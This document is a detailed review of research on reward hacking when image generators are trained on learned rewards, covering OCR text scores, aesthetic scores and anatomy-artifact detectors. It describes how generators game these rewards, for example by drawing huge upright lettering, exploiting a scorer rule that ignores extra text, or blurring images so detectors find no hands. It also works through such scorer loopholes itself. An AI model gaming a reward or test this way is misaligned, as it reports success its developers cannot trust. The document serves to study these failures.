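In Black and colleagues' main experiment with LLaVA, the prompts described animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes. The pictures matched the prompts better after training, but nearly all became more like cartoons or artwork. The researchers suggest that such scenes may appear mostly as illustrations in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation would point to a fault in LLaVA as a judge, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

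### Images unlike those the reward model learned from

A reward model is trained on a finite set of judgements but returns a number for any image, including kinds that nobody rated. The Aesthetic Score, for example, is a linear formula fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and most of the top-rated images were artwork. When Black and colleagues trained an image generator on this score, its realistic pictures of animals turned into artistic drawings. These drawings were still similar to images that people had rated, so the score reflected the raters' preference for art, but it rewarded that style even when nobody had asked for it.

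Black and colleagues report that further training on any of their objectives eventually raised the reward by destroying all meaningful image content. The raters probably hadn't seen many such pictures, let alone liked them. A linear formula fitted to the rated images extends their trends to any new picture, however different it is from them.

He and colleagues treat this as a general cause of reward hacking because, they argue, learned rewards are accurate only within their training data. As evidence, they show images that the training reward ranked much higher than Aesthetic Score and ImageReward did, many of which were poor. But the training rewards were OCR and GenEval, which measure different things from the two comparison models, so part of the disagreement may come from that difference rather than from unfamiliar images. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar images, an experiment would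 have to compare the same reward model's errors on familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Direct access to the reward's gradient

A 512 × 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values. Tiny changes to many of them along the reward's gradient can add up to a large increase in the reward without improving anything a viewer would notice. A generator trained on the gradient can learn to produce the patterns these changes create.

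The best-known example is ReFL, which trains on ImageReward's gradient. In early 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own policy-gradient method and three others, training each on the same 1.5 million prompts. ReFL reached by far the highest ImageReward score, 1.29, against 0.17 for the base model and 0.85 for the policy gradient. But its pictures were overloaded with detail and high-frequency noise, which looks like fine grain. It ranked fourth of the five methods in human preference, while the policy gradient ranked first. The Aesthetic Score did not reflect these flaws and rose slightly under ReFL, from 5.78 to 5.85.

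Zhang and colleagues suspect that direct access to the gradient makes such methods more prone to reward hacking. Their comparison does not establish this, because the methods stopped at very different scores. ReFL might have looked no worse than the policy gradient at 0.85. DRaFT, which also uses gradients, reached 0.82 and ranked above ReFL. Zhang and colleagues' own policy-gradient method also produced grainy pictures when they removed the part of its training that imitates real images.

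Reward hacking does not require gradients. The generator got no gradient from LLaVA's descriptions, but it still learned to write numbers instead of drawing animals. Gradients probably let training find weaknesses sooner, including some too fine-grained to find by comparing scores.

### Does a common target for all prompts cause reward hacking?

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (May 2026) proposes that reward hacking can also occur because training pushes all prompts towards one target score, even though some prompts allow higher scores than others. Some images would then have to score higher than any acceptable image for their prompt can. Suppose the best acceptable picture of a grey wall scores 0.6 and the best picture of a carnival scores 0.9. If training aims at 0.9 for both, the generator can reach the target for the wall only by producing an unacceptable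 picture.

The paper supports the claim that the highest possible score differs between prompts by scoring 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts. Both the range of scores and the top score clearly varied by prompt. The best of 50 pictures gives only a lower limit on the highest possible score, but the differences are plausible and fit how reward models work.

The link to reward hacking is much weaker. The paper criticises losses of the form C − r(x), where C is the common target. Since C is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient. Such a loss has no stopping point, so it would drive scores past the ceiling even if every prompt had the same ceiling. In Flow-GRPO, subtracting the group mean also removes any constant difference between prompts. In its formal argument, the paper asserts, without deriving it, that quality falls once a score passes the ceiling.

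Its experiments trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on four rewards at once and counted how often a picture beat the base model's on all four. With a common target, the best of four weightings did so for 13.4% of pictures. A weighted sum using the estimated ceilings reached 13.7%, while giving each reward its own ceiling reached only 10.8%. If different ceilings were the main problem, taking them into account should have helped more.

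The complete method did better, at 17.1%, and ten annotators preferred its pictures in 61% to 80% of comparisons with the base model and six alternatives. It matches whole sets of scores to the best sets found for each prompt, and it also uses a language model to spot deteriorating pictures, drop the reward responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint. Without this monitor, prompt-specific targets improved 34% of pictures on both of the rewards that best predict human choices, against at most 30% for a common target, but improved only 7.4% on all four rewards. Adding the monitor raised that last figure to 14.9%, so much of the overall gain seems to come from removing unreliable rewards.

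One of the paper's examples also does not fit well with its definition of reward hacking, which requires a rising score. Experts identified reward hacking caused by HPS from step 200 onwards for one prompt, but the average HPS score for that prompt fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500.

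## How do generators exploit rewards for legible text?

Most text rewards compare the words a prompt asks for with the words that OCR software reads in the image. A generator can raise this score by spelling better, but also by drawing lettering that suits the software, such as huge letters facing the viewer or malformed letters that the software reads as correct.

### The usual reward and the price of extra text

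Flow-GRPO's text reward is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the requested text. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual text reward. Spaces and capitals are ignored, so if a sign should read "OPEN LATE" and the software detects "openlat", one of the eight letters is missing and the reward is 0.875.

The scorer released with Flow-GRPO adds a rule to this formula. Pref-Restoration's code includes a copy of that scorer, *ocr.py*, which takes the text between the first pair of double quotation marks in the prompt as the target. It joins everything the software reads into one string and sets the distance to 0 if the target appears anywhere in that string. Otherwise it applies the usual formula, with a minimum of 0.

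| What the software reads | Reward with the released rule | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| openlate | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| openlat | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| openlatbakery | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| openlatebakery | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| openlateopenlateopenlate | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The rule sensibly avoids penalizing a picture of a shopfront for also showing the word "BAKERY", since real shopfronts carry other lettering. But once the target text is complete, no added text lowers the score, even if it is repetition or gibberish. The rule also ignores word boundaries, so a sign that says "CHOCOLATE" earns full marks for the target "late".

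The same added text lowers the reward when the target still contains an error. If the target is missing one letter, adding the word "BAKERY" elsewhere in the picture lowers the reward from 0.875 to 0.375. This may be why OCR training does not necessarily fill pictures with stray words. Zhu and colleagues observed less unrequested text in pictures by Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, after training on an OCR reward.

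The newer code in VeRL-Omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr* (2026), part of a library for training generators, reads text with a language model that accepts images, but it still gives the target full marks wherever it appears. VeRL-Omni's *Quickstart* tutorial applies this kind of scoring to the original Flow-GRPO prompts.

A reward can also penalize extra text. *VAR RL Done Right* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds a completeness score to a similarity score, each at most 1, then subtracts 0.6 times the fraction of characters in the target and the reading that are unmatched. If the target is "OPEN LATE" and the sign says it twice, 8 of the 24 characters are unmatched, so the sign loses 0.2 of a possible 2 points. If a word appears several times, the completeness score uses the copy that the software read with the least confidence, so a generator gains nothing by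 repeating a word until one copy is clear. Training with this reward raised the word accuracy of the generator NextFlow from 0.55 to 0.78. The experiments varied the training method but not the reward, so they do not show how much the penalty for extra text contributed.

### Larger, bolder and straighter lettering

The best evidence of damage from an OCR reward concerns the size and style of the lettering. *GDRO*, published in January 2026, compares its own training method with Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev, an open-weights image generator from Black Forest Labs. On 1,024 test prompts, Flow-GRPO raised the OCR score from 0.58 to 0.87 after 160 steps and to 0.95 after 400. As the score rose, the lettering became larger and bolder and turned to face the viewer, while the scenes around it lost detail. In one example, a map became a giant banner and lost all its map features.

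Errors in the OCR software encourage this change. For one prompt, FLUX.1 drew slanted text with mistakes. After GDRO training, the text was still slanted but correct to a human reader, yet the software scored it only 0.50. After Flow-GRPO training, the text was upright and scored 1.0, but it was so large that it crowded out details the prompt had asked for. Training therefore favours upright lettering over equally correct slanted lettering. Low resolution may also contribute, because small letters have few pixels in the 512 × 512 images used in the experiments.

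GDRO trains only on pictures drawn in advance. The base model draws 16 pictures for each of 19,653 prompts, and a program scores them. Training then uses groups of six pictures. For each picture, the method computes an implicit reward, which is the base model's denoising error minus the trained network's, multiplied by a constant. A high implicit reward means the picture has become more probable than it was under the base model.

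The OCR scores set targets for these implicit rewards. Each picture's target share is exp(r/τ) divided by the sum of exp(r/τ) over the group, where r is its OCR score and τ is 0.05. In a group of two pictures that score 1.0 and 0.9, the target shares would be 88% and 12%. Training penalises mismatches between these shares and the ones the implicit rewards produce. It then sets the best picture aside and repeats the comparison for the rest. As in DPO, this loss can fall while the network gets worse at drawing the best picture, so GDRO adds the ordinary denoising error on that picture as a separate term.

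### What people noticed

*GDRO* also reports a user study on FLUX.1. For each of 20 prompts, 21 people saw four pictures and picked the best one for text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality, giving 420 judgements for each criterion. They could also choose a tie among the three trained versions.

| Version of FLUX.1 | OCR score | Best text accuracy | Best match with prompt | Best quality |
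|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 1.90% | 26.67% | 33.10% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.48% | 33.10% | 33.81% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 3.81% | 16.90% | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 6.19% | 9.52% | 8.09% |
| Tie among the trained versions | – | 82.62% | 13.81% | 7.14% |

The first part of the rise in the OCR score reflected a real improvement, because people almost never chose the base model for text accuracy. But in 82.62% of judgements they saw no difference between the trained versions, although one scored 0.95 and the others 0.87. The rise from 0.87 to 0.95 therefore counts as reward hacking. Over the same stretch of training, the share of quality wins fell from 17.86% to 8.09%. The images also lost scenery, but this loss was not measured.

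People chose one winner out of four, so the two Flow-GRPO versions may have split votes because they resemble each other. Together they won 26% of the judgements on match with the prompt, about the same as the base model. They also won 26% on quality, still less than the base model's 33%. Comparing GDRO with the earlier Flow-GRPO version is fairer, since both had an OCR score of 0.87, and GDRO won on quality almost twice as often. This suggests that the loss of quality at a given OCR score is not fixed.

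To follow the damage without asking people, *GDRO* combines the OCR score r with UnifiedReward, which here gives separate marks from 1 to 5 for match with the prompt, coherence and style. If u is the average of the three marks, the corrected score is

r × (u − 3) + 0.2

where the 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw.

| Version of FLUX.1 | OCR score | Average mark u | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
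| Base model | 0.584 | 3.426 | 0.449 |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.871 | 3.400 | 0.548 |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.954 | 3.295 | 0.481 |
| GDRO, 300 steps | 0.872 | 3.419 | 0.570 |

The corrected score falls from 0.548 to 0.481 as the OCR score of the Flow-GRPO model rises from 0.87 to 0.95. (For GDRO, the published marks give 0.565 instead of 0.570, which doesn't change the order.) The fall depends heavily on the number subtracted from u. The average mark dropped by only 3%, but after subtracting 3 the drop is about a quarter. Subtracting 1, the lowest possible mark, would have made the product rise from 2.09 to 2.19. The formula is therefore a convenient summary of a decline that people had already noticed, but weak evidence of one by itself.

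A similar pattern appeared when the reward was GenEval. Flow-GRPO's images came to resemble flat drawings on plain backgrounds. For this task, the corrected score leaves out the rating for how well an image matches its prompt, because that rating rose as the damage got worse. GenEval prompts name only objects and their attributes, so an image can lose its background and still match. Flow-GRPO's corrected score fell from 0.476 at a GenEval score of 0.85 to 0.464 at 0.89, which is slightly below the base model's 0.465. GDRO's corrected score was 0.515 at a GenEval score of 0.85.

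### Penalty weights and other training methods

Like Flow-GRPO, GDRO has a penalty weight, β. With β at 6, the OCR score rose quickly, reaching 0.85 by about step 100, but the pictures were striped and badly degraded even though the words looked right. With β at 12, the OCR score and the corrected score both rose steadily. On GenEval, however, a β of 6 did better than 12, and training collapsed only when β was as low as 4. *GDRO* suggests that correcting a word changes less of a picture than correcting the number, position or kind of objects, so a text reward can work under a tighter limit. A penalty weight that is safe for one narrow reward may therefore be too low or too high for another.

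The training method also affects the kind of damage. DPO kept more of the scenery than Flow-GRPO did, but by the time its OCR score reached about 0.82, it was close to collapse. It had turned the requested text into a watermark in one picture and caused local distortions in another. GDRO lasted longer, but its corrected score eventually fell too, and the paper concludes that GDRO cannot fully prevent reward hacking. GDRO may have done better because it learns only from pictures the base model generated, which may limit how far the lettering can grow.

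By contrast, Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, reported very little reward hacking when they raised text accuracy from 59% to 92% on a different generator. *GDRO* does not give the weight of the KL penalty in its Flow-GRPO runs, so the difference may come from the penalty, the generator or how closely each group examined the images.

### Malformed letters that still read correctly

OCR software learns to recover words from imperfect pictures, including words partly hidden behind other objects, so it can read a malformed letter in a generated picture as the correct one. Zhu and colleagues describe two ways this inflates the reward. The software may output the intended word despite missing or extra strokes, or it may skip a blurred or warped stretch of text, which then adds nothing to the edit distance.

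To measure the problem, they tested how well various programs count the malformed characters in a picture. They accepted a count if it lay between 0.7 times the true number and the true number divided by 0.7. They scored the programs by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported faults that are real) with recall (the share of real faults that the program finds) and equals 1 for a perfect program.

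| Program | F1, English pictures | F1, Chinese pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5, OCR software | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| InternVL3-8B, an open model | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| TextPecker, trained from InternVL3-8B | 0.870 | 0.927 |

The zero for PP-OCRv5 is unsurprising, because OCR software outputs text and has no obvious way to report a malformed letter. The low scores for GPT-5 and InternVL3 are more informative, since both were instructed to mark such letters. TextPecker had a large advantage because Zhu and colleagues had trained it on about 1.4 million samples labelled for this task. Annotators marked malformed characters in pictures from several generators. Chinese has thousands of characters and far more possible faults than anyone could collect, so a program also created faulty Chinese characters by deleting, swapping or adding strokes.

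TextPecker did less well on images from a Gemini generator whose output was not in its training data. Its F1 was 0.752 on ordinary lettering and 0.571 on extremely stylised lettering. Artistic fonts bend and join strokes on purpose, so errors in them are hard to define. A generator trained with this detector as a reward might therefore avoid decorative lettering, much as an OCR reward can push it away from a readable curly script.

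### A reward for both wording and shape

Zhu and colleagues use the detector in a reward with two equal parts. The structure score is

1 − 5 × (malformed characters / all characters in the picture)

with results below 0 counting as 0. The factor of 5 makes rare faults expensive. For the wording score, a program pairs the requested words with the words in the picture so that their total difference is as small as possible. The difference between two paired words is their edit distance relative to their length. Every word without a partner counts as a full error. The program adds up these errors, divides by the larger of the two word counts and subtracts the result from 1.

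If the final E on the "OPEN LATE" sign is malformed, OCR software might still read the sign correctly and give it 1.0. TextPecker replaces the malformed letter with a marker. If the marker counts as one wrong letter, "LATE" differs from the target by a quarter, and the wording score is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. The structure score is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. One malformed letter therefore cuts the total reward sharply, from 1 to 0.625.

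Extra words lower the wording score, which closes the loophole in the Flow-GRPO rule, but well-formed extra letters can still raise the total score by diluting the share of malformed ones. If the faulty sign also carried the unrequested but perfectly drawn word "REFRESHMENTS", the structure score would rise to 1 − 5/20 = 0.75 and the wording score would fall to 1 − 1.25/3 = 0.583. The total would be 0.667, higher than without the extra word. A short extra word would not raise the total. Zhu and colleagues report that unrequested text became less common under their reward, so there is no sign that their generators exploited this gap.

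### How much did the blind spot matter?

Training with a reward that misses malformed letters still removed most of them in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. They trained FLUX.1 with several versions of the reward and tested it on 314 English prompts, with four pictures for each. They scored the pictures with TextPecker, this time without the factor of 5.

| Reward used to train FLUX.1 | Structure score | Wording score |
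|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| OCR software, edit distance | 0.976 | 0.602 |
| OCR software, word pairing | 0.976 | 0.644 |
| TextPecker as reader, word pairing | 0.984 | 0.702 |
| TextPecker, wording and structure | 0.988 | 0.719 |

Plain OCR training raised the structure score from 0.672 to 0.976, about 96% of the improvement that the full TextPecker reward achieved. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed a similar pattern, rising from 0.671 to 0.940 with OCR and to 0.959 with TextPecker. This is probably because OCR often misreads badly malformed letters, so a reward for correct reading usually favours well-formed ones. Larger lettering may also help, because big letters are easier to form and TextPecker's scores don't account for size.

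The benefit of the better detector is harder to judge because the program that scored the pictures also supplied the reward. TextPecker training should do well on TextPecker's scale even if people would notice no improvement. Other measures do not always agree with it. On a test with several pieces of text per picture, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had higher word accuracy after TextPecker training than after OCR training (0.596 against 0.513), but a lower wording score (0.593 against 0.671). Zhu and colleagues blame the measures that use ordinary OCR, which they think score malformed text too highly. An error in their own detector would also produce a disagreement, and only human judgements could settle which explanation is right.

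Zhu and colleagues also say that training on text rewards alone "inevitably degrades" a generator's aesthetics and image quality. To counter this, they add two general quality scores to the reward, but publish only text results for these runs, so the size of the loss remains unknown.

### Chinese characters and the cost of correcting them

In English, a wrong letter often changes the word, which OCR software detects, but a Chinese character with a missing or extra stroke usually still reads as the intended character. In *TextVerifier* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues show a clearly wrong character that the newer PP-OCRv6 software read with a confidence above 0.99. They built a checker that takes a picture of a character and the identity of the intended character, and decides whether the drawing is correct.

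The checker compares the picture with correct examples of the same character. For each character, Chen and colleagues sorted 500 normal examples into ten typical forms, which allows for different fonts and styles. The score is the picture's distance from the nearest form. During training, the network also learned from descriptions of how each character's components fit together. When a plain label replaced these descriptions, the checker found 65% of errors instead of 86%.

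A model that learned to repaint text within pictures supplied realistic errors for training the checker. An early version of the model and a later one repainted the same character in the same place. The later drawing was usually better and the background hardly changed, so the pairs taught the checker to notice small faults in the strokes without anyone labeling them by hand.

Annotators marked 642 of 7,358 characters from generated pictures as faulty. On the full set, TextVerifier reached an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.590 for TextPecker and at best 0.526 for PP-OCRv6. The same version of TextPecker had scored 0.925 on its developers' own Chinese test. TextPecker wrongly flagged 531 of the 6,716 correct characters, while TextVerifier flagged 113. The two tests differ because TextPecker also treats blur and general deformation as faults, while the annotators here judged only whether each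 character had the right strokes and components.

The F1 score understates how much false alarms matter in a reward. TextPecker wrongly flags about 8% of correct characters. If that rate also held for whole pictures, it would flag about three characters on a flawless 40-character sign, and the factor of 5 would cut the sign's structure score to roughly 0.6. Training would then favour correct characters that happen not to trigger the detector.

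Chen and colleagues used their checker to train Qwen-Image with Flow-GRPO. Each character scores 1 if its distance from the nearest correct form is within a threshold, 0 if the distance is at least twice the threshold, and an intermediate value for distances in between. The average character score makes up 90% of the glyph score, and the worst character's score makes up the other 10%. The text describes an average, but the printed formula has a maximum, which would give an image with one good character nearly the full glyph score. The glyph score makes up 80% of the reward, and an ordinary edit-distance score makes up the other 20%.

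| Reward used to train Qwen-Image | Characters judged correct | Diversity (DreamSim) | Aesthetics (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.812 | 0.2023 | 0.6645 |
| TextPecker | 0.919 | 0.1651 | 0.6288 |
| TextVerifier | 0.915 | 0.1753 | 0.6330 |

DreamSim uses neural networks to measure how different two pictures look, so a lower value means less variety. Training with either reward corrected more than half of the faulty characters but reduced variety, by 18% with TextPecker and 13% with TextVerifier. ImageReward fell slightly in both cases. The gap of 0.004 between them is too small to be strong evidence without repeated training runs. TextVerifier's clearer advantage is its smaller size, with 0.36 billion parameters against TextPecker's 8.29 billion.

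TextVerifier was also used to judge which characters were correct, so the 0.915 for the generator trained on it has the same weakness as TextPecker's structure scores. The 0.919 for the generator trained on TextPecker is more convincing because a different program judged it from the one it trained on. That score is at least evidence that the improvement was not specific to one detector.

Training on the edit-distance score alone raised the share of correct characters only from 0.812 to 0.822. FLUX.1's English letters improved much more, which may be because FLUX.1 started with many faults that made words unreadable, whereas Qwen-Image already wrote readable Chinese with small errors in the strokes. Zhu and colleagues' Chinese results for Qwen-Image lie in between, with a structure score of 0.933 before training, 0.953 after OCR training and 0.973 after TextPecker training. The blind spot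 of OCR rewards seems to matter most once a generator's remaining faults no longer prevent reading.

### Eight yes-or-no checks

Another approach is to ask a general language model about specific faults. *TextAlign* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) makes three separate requests to Qwen3.5-9B, which accepts images. The first asks whether the picture lacks readable text and whether any letters are badly misshapen. The second asks about missing, added and replaced words, and the third about missing, added and replaced letters. The reward is the share of these eight checks that find no fault.

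This formula treats every kind of fault as equally serious and does not count how often it occurs. A sign with one missing letter scores 0.875, and so does a sign with a letter missing from every word, because each fails one check. A blank sign would fail the checks for readable text and missing words, and perhaps the one for missing letters, so it would score 0.75 or 0.625. A sign with misshapen letters, an added word, a replaced word and an added letter would score 0.5, so the formula can rank a blank sign above a poor attempt. In practice, the share of requested words that appeared in the pictures rose for all three generators Cui and colleagues tested, so training did not teach them to leave text out.

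The main tests used separate OCR software to measure the text, which avoids the circularity in the TextPecker and TextVerifier results. The figures below are for GRPO training. Word F1 measures the overlap between the requested words and those in the picture.

| Generator | Word F1, before → after | ImageReward, before → after | HPSv3, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.505 → 0.543 | 0.682 → 0.685 | 10.60 → 10.63 |
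| FLUX.1-dev | 0.532 → 0.583 | 0.744 → 0.724 | 11.84 → 11.88 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.866 → 0.888 | 0.926 → 0.928 | 12.16 → 12.13 |

General quality scores hardly changed, and in a user study people preferred the trained versions of FLUX.1 and Z-Image-Turbo to the base models for both text accuracy and how well the text fitted into the picture. The text improvements also appeared on an outside test that used OCR measures. On a further test with long texts, however, Qwen3.5-9B was used both to read the text and to supply the reward, so those results are less independent evidence of improvement.

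Cui and colleagues tested whether all three groups of checks were necessary by removing one group at a time. For FLUX.1, every removal lowered the word F1, from 0.583 to between 0.536 and 0.543. For Z-Image-Turbo, the losses were much smaller, and removing the checks on words raised the character-level score from 0.889 to 0.900. They did not train any generator on a plain OCR reward for comparison.

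That comparison would be important for interpreting the low level of damage. TextAlign's gains in text rendering were modest, and in *GDRO*'s Flow-GRPO runs most of the visible damage appeared after the OCR score had risen a long way. TextAlign's checks may be harder to exploit than an edit distance, or training may have stopped before exploiting them became worthwhile.

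## How are rewards for correct anatomy built, and what do they miss?

An OCR reward can compare the text on a sign with the words in the prompt, but a picture of a body has no such target. A prompt for a woman playing the violin does not say where each finger belongs, and many positions would be correct. A program that checked for five visible fingers would reject some correct hands, because fingers can curl around the bow, disappear behind the violin's neck or lie outside the frame. An unseen finger is an error only if nothing in the picture explains its absence.

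People find these judgements difficult too, so an anatomy reward learns from labels that careful people dispute. For *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to check 600 generated pictures each for faulty hands. Measured against the original datasets' labels, their majority vote had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.62, so it missed more than a third of the pictures that earlier annotators had marked as faulty. Agreement between pairs of raters averaged 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about small, blurred, stylised or partly covered hands.

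### Boxes around malformed parts

*Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) introduced the Human Artifact Dataset, an early large collection of such labels for 37,554 pictures from four generators. Annotators drew boxes around badly drawn faces, torsos, arms, hands, legs and feet. If a figure had a missing or extra part, they boxed the whole figure. They did not mark a part as missing if something in the scene could reasonably hide it or if the prompt said it was absent.

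Wang and colleagues used these labels to train HADM, a pair of detectors, one for malformed parts and one for extra or missing parts. The table shows their average precision, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

| Body part | Malformed | Extra | Missing |
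|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 53.4 | 26.9 | 5.2 |
| Torso | 27.6 | 38.5 | 2.4 |
| Arm | 28.9 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Hand | 74.5 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| Leg | 28.1 | 37.5 | 21.0 |
| Feet | 47.3 | 41.7 | 38.2 |

The zero accuracies for missing arms and hands are based on only seven test examples, so they are imprecise. The scarcity of examples is also a problem for a reward, because a detector trained on few missing hands will penalise malformed hands far more reliably than missing ones. Accuracy also depends on the generator. For malformed hands, it was 80.1 on images from SDXL, an open generator from 2023, but 48.2 on images from DALL-E 3, whose errors were rarer and subtler. This kind of reward may therefore become less reliable as training improves the generator.

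General preference rewards are no substitute for rewards built to check anatomy. Wang and colleagues used HPS v2 and ImageReward to separate pictures with body artifacts from clean ones, and both did worse than chance.

HADM was first used in training indirectly, to label new SDXL pictures with phrases such as "weird hand". The generator then trained on the pictures with those phrases in their captions. At generation time, the same phrases served as negative prompts, which describe what to avoid. Fifteen people compared 200 pairs of pictures. They judged the trained model's picture to have fewer or milder body artifacts in 55% of cases and the original model's in 39%.

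### Maps of faulty pixels

A box drawn around a flaw also covers correct pixels. *DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector that rates, from 0 to 1, its confidence that each pixel belongs to an artifact. The detector looks for distorted hands and faces and extra limbs, as well as malformed words and watermarks. The training loss is the average confidence over all pixels where it is above 0.1. The gradient of this loss passes back through the last quarter of the denoising steps, so most of the correction falls on the regions the detector marks.

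The main difficulty was false alarms. Earlier datasets with pixel labels contained many pictures from weak generators, in which hands were usually wrong, and a detector trained on them marked almost every hand and face as wrong. Wang and colleagues added real photographs and 2,000 difficult generated pictures labelled by people. The improved detector then labelled more pictures, bringing the total above a million. On real photographs, where every mark is a false alarm, the mean squared error fell from 0.979% to 0.002%.

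They trained three generators with this detector. In the table, a picture counts as flagged if any pixel's confidence exceeds 0.5. The last two columns come from 24 people who had to choose between a picture from before training and one from after.

| Generator | Pictures flagged, before → after | Trained version chosen for fewer artifacts | Trained version chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 83% → 22% | 64% | 51% |
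| SDXL | 55% → 28% | 68% | 48% |
| Kolors | 65% → 29% | 61% | 51% |

People saw an improvement, and general quality hardly changed. For FLUX.1, they chose the trained version 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if training had made no difference. The improvement seems smaller in people's choices than in the detector's scores, though the two measures are not directly comparable. The second column is not independent evidence, because the same detector supplied the training signal.

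The most informative result comes from a failed version, which is a clear case of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1 with the older kind of detector, which marked nearly every hand and face. The detector's artifact confidence wavered and then dropped sharply as the pictures became blurred. The ImageReward score fell from 1.18 to −0.88. The researchers suspect that the detector penalised almost every picture, good or bad, which drove the generator to a shortcut. A blurred picture presumably has no recognisable hand left to mark.

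A better detector only delayed the problem. After three passes through the training prompts, the ImageReward score was 1.18, the same as before training. After ten passes, the pictures had become overly smooth and the score had fallen to 0.90. Mixing in ordinary training on real images kept the score at 1.18 even after ten passes.

### A hand score for video

Hands are harder still in video, where they move fast and occupy few pixels. *InfinityHuman* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that turns one picture and a soundtrack into a video of a person speaking. To build its hand reward, the team assembled 10,000 pairs of hand images and used them to adapt an existing preference model. During training, the hands in one random frame of the video are scored, and the gradient is used to update the generator. The loss is T − r, where r is the score and T is a threshold for acceptable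 hands. As printed, T is a constant and has no effect on the gradient, so training keeps pushing the score up even after it passes the threshold.

The reward scores each frame separately, so it does not measure whether a hand keeps the same number of fingers from one frame to the next, or whether it moves at all. On a test with upper-body videos, a keypoint detector, which locates joints, gave InfinityHuman's hands a higher confidence score (0.90) than any rival's. The next best rival scored 0.86, but its hands also varied more in position (28.7, against 16.0 for InfinityHuman). Stiller hands are easier to draw well, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in movement to the reward, and some other rivals' hands moved even less.

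### Judges built from a few hundred labels

All these scorers need thousands of labels, and new generators make new kinds of errors. ArtifactLens instead uses a general language model that accepts images, without changing its weights. It splits the task among specialists, each checking for one fault, such as a deformed hand or a missing leg. A program crops the picture around each person and gives the model the crop, the whole picture and ten labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the picture. A second program rewrites the instructions and keeps the wording that works best. If any specialist finds a fault in any crop, the whole picture counts as faulty.

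The examples matter most. On one of the tests, removing them cut the F1 of the version built on GPT-4o from 0.82 to 0.36. In the HADM study, by contrast, giving GPT-4o four fixed examples had not helped. Burgess and colleagues compared several detectors on five datasets of human artifacts, with these average results:

| Detector | Training pictures | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
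| DiffDoctor | Over 1 million, mostly labelled automatically | 0.783 | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| HADM | About 33,000 | 0.773 | 0.759 | 0.758 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | None | 0.817 | 0.435 | 0.560 |
| ArtifactLens with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 5,000 | 0.755 | 0.906 | 0.817 |

ArtifactLens reached an F1 of 0.744 with only 400 training pictures. DiffDoctor's detector missed more than half of the faulty pictures, so a picture it passes may well contain a malformed body. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the detector concentrates on missing and extra parts, but its definition of an artifact includes distorted hands and faces. The automatic labelling may also explain the misses, since the developers say it made the detector more cautious.

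The F1 scores look less impressive given that between 65% and 71% of pictures in the five datasets contain an artifact. If the test pictures have the same rates, a program that flagged every picture would reach an F1 of about 0.81, almost the same as ArtifactLens. The precision and recall in the table would then mean that ArtifactLens flags roughly 60% of clean pictures. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it matters because false alarms ruined the pictures in the failed DiffDoctor run.

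The problem is made worse by the rule that a picture counts as faulty if any specialist reports a fault in any crop. Suppose each specialist wrongly reports a fault in 5% of crops, independently of the others. With seven specialists, a flawless picture of one person has a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a flawless picture of three people has a 66% chance. A picture with no people has no chance of one, so training a generator on this judge would reward it for drawing fewer people. Burgess and colleagues propose artifact detectors as reward models, but their main experiments test detection, not training.

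### Located defects as spatial rewards

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't identify which part of the picture to change. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, trained a language model to list each defect with a box, a type, a description and an importance score from 1 to 100. The type is either an artifact, such as fused fingers or garbled text, or a mismatch with the prompt. For the training data, 112 annotators drew boxes on 30,096 pictures from four recent generators, and Gemini 3 Pro added the importance scores. In a check on 500 defects, human ratings were within one level of Gemini's on a five-level severity scale in 97% of cases.

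Their method, BoxFlow-GRPO, turns the list into a reward that varies across the picture. At each location, the reward is

R − 0.5 × σ × A − 0.05 × σ × M

Here R is an ordinary reward for the whole picture (UnifiedReward in the experiments), and σ is its standard deviation within the group of pictures for one prompt. A is the importance of the most serious artifact box covering the location, divided by 100, or 0 if no artifact box covers it. M is the same measure for mismatch boxes. Mismatches have a smaller weight because their boxes are about ten times as large. If σ is 0.1 and a malformed hand has an importance of 80, the reward inside its box falls by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04.

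The program also calculates the advantage separately for each location across the group's eight pictures. This directs the correction to the hand, but the pictures do not line up, so a patch with a malformed hand in one may be compared with patches of bare wall in the other seven. If the pictures have the same overall reward, the wall scores higher than the malformed hand, and a perfect hand scores no higher than the wall.

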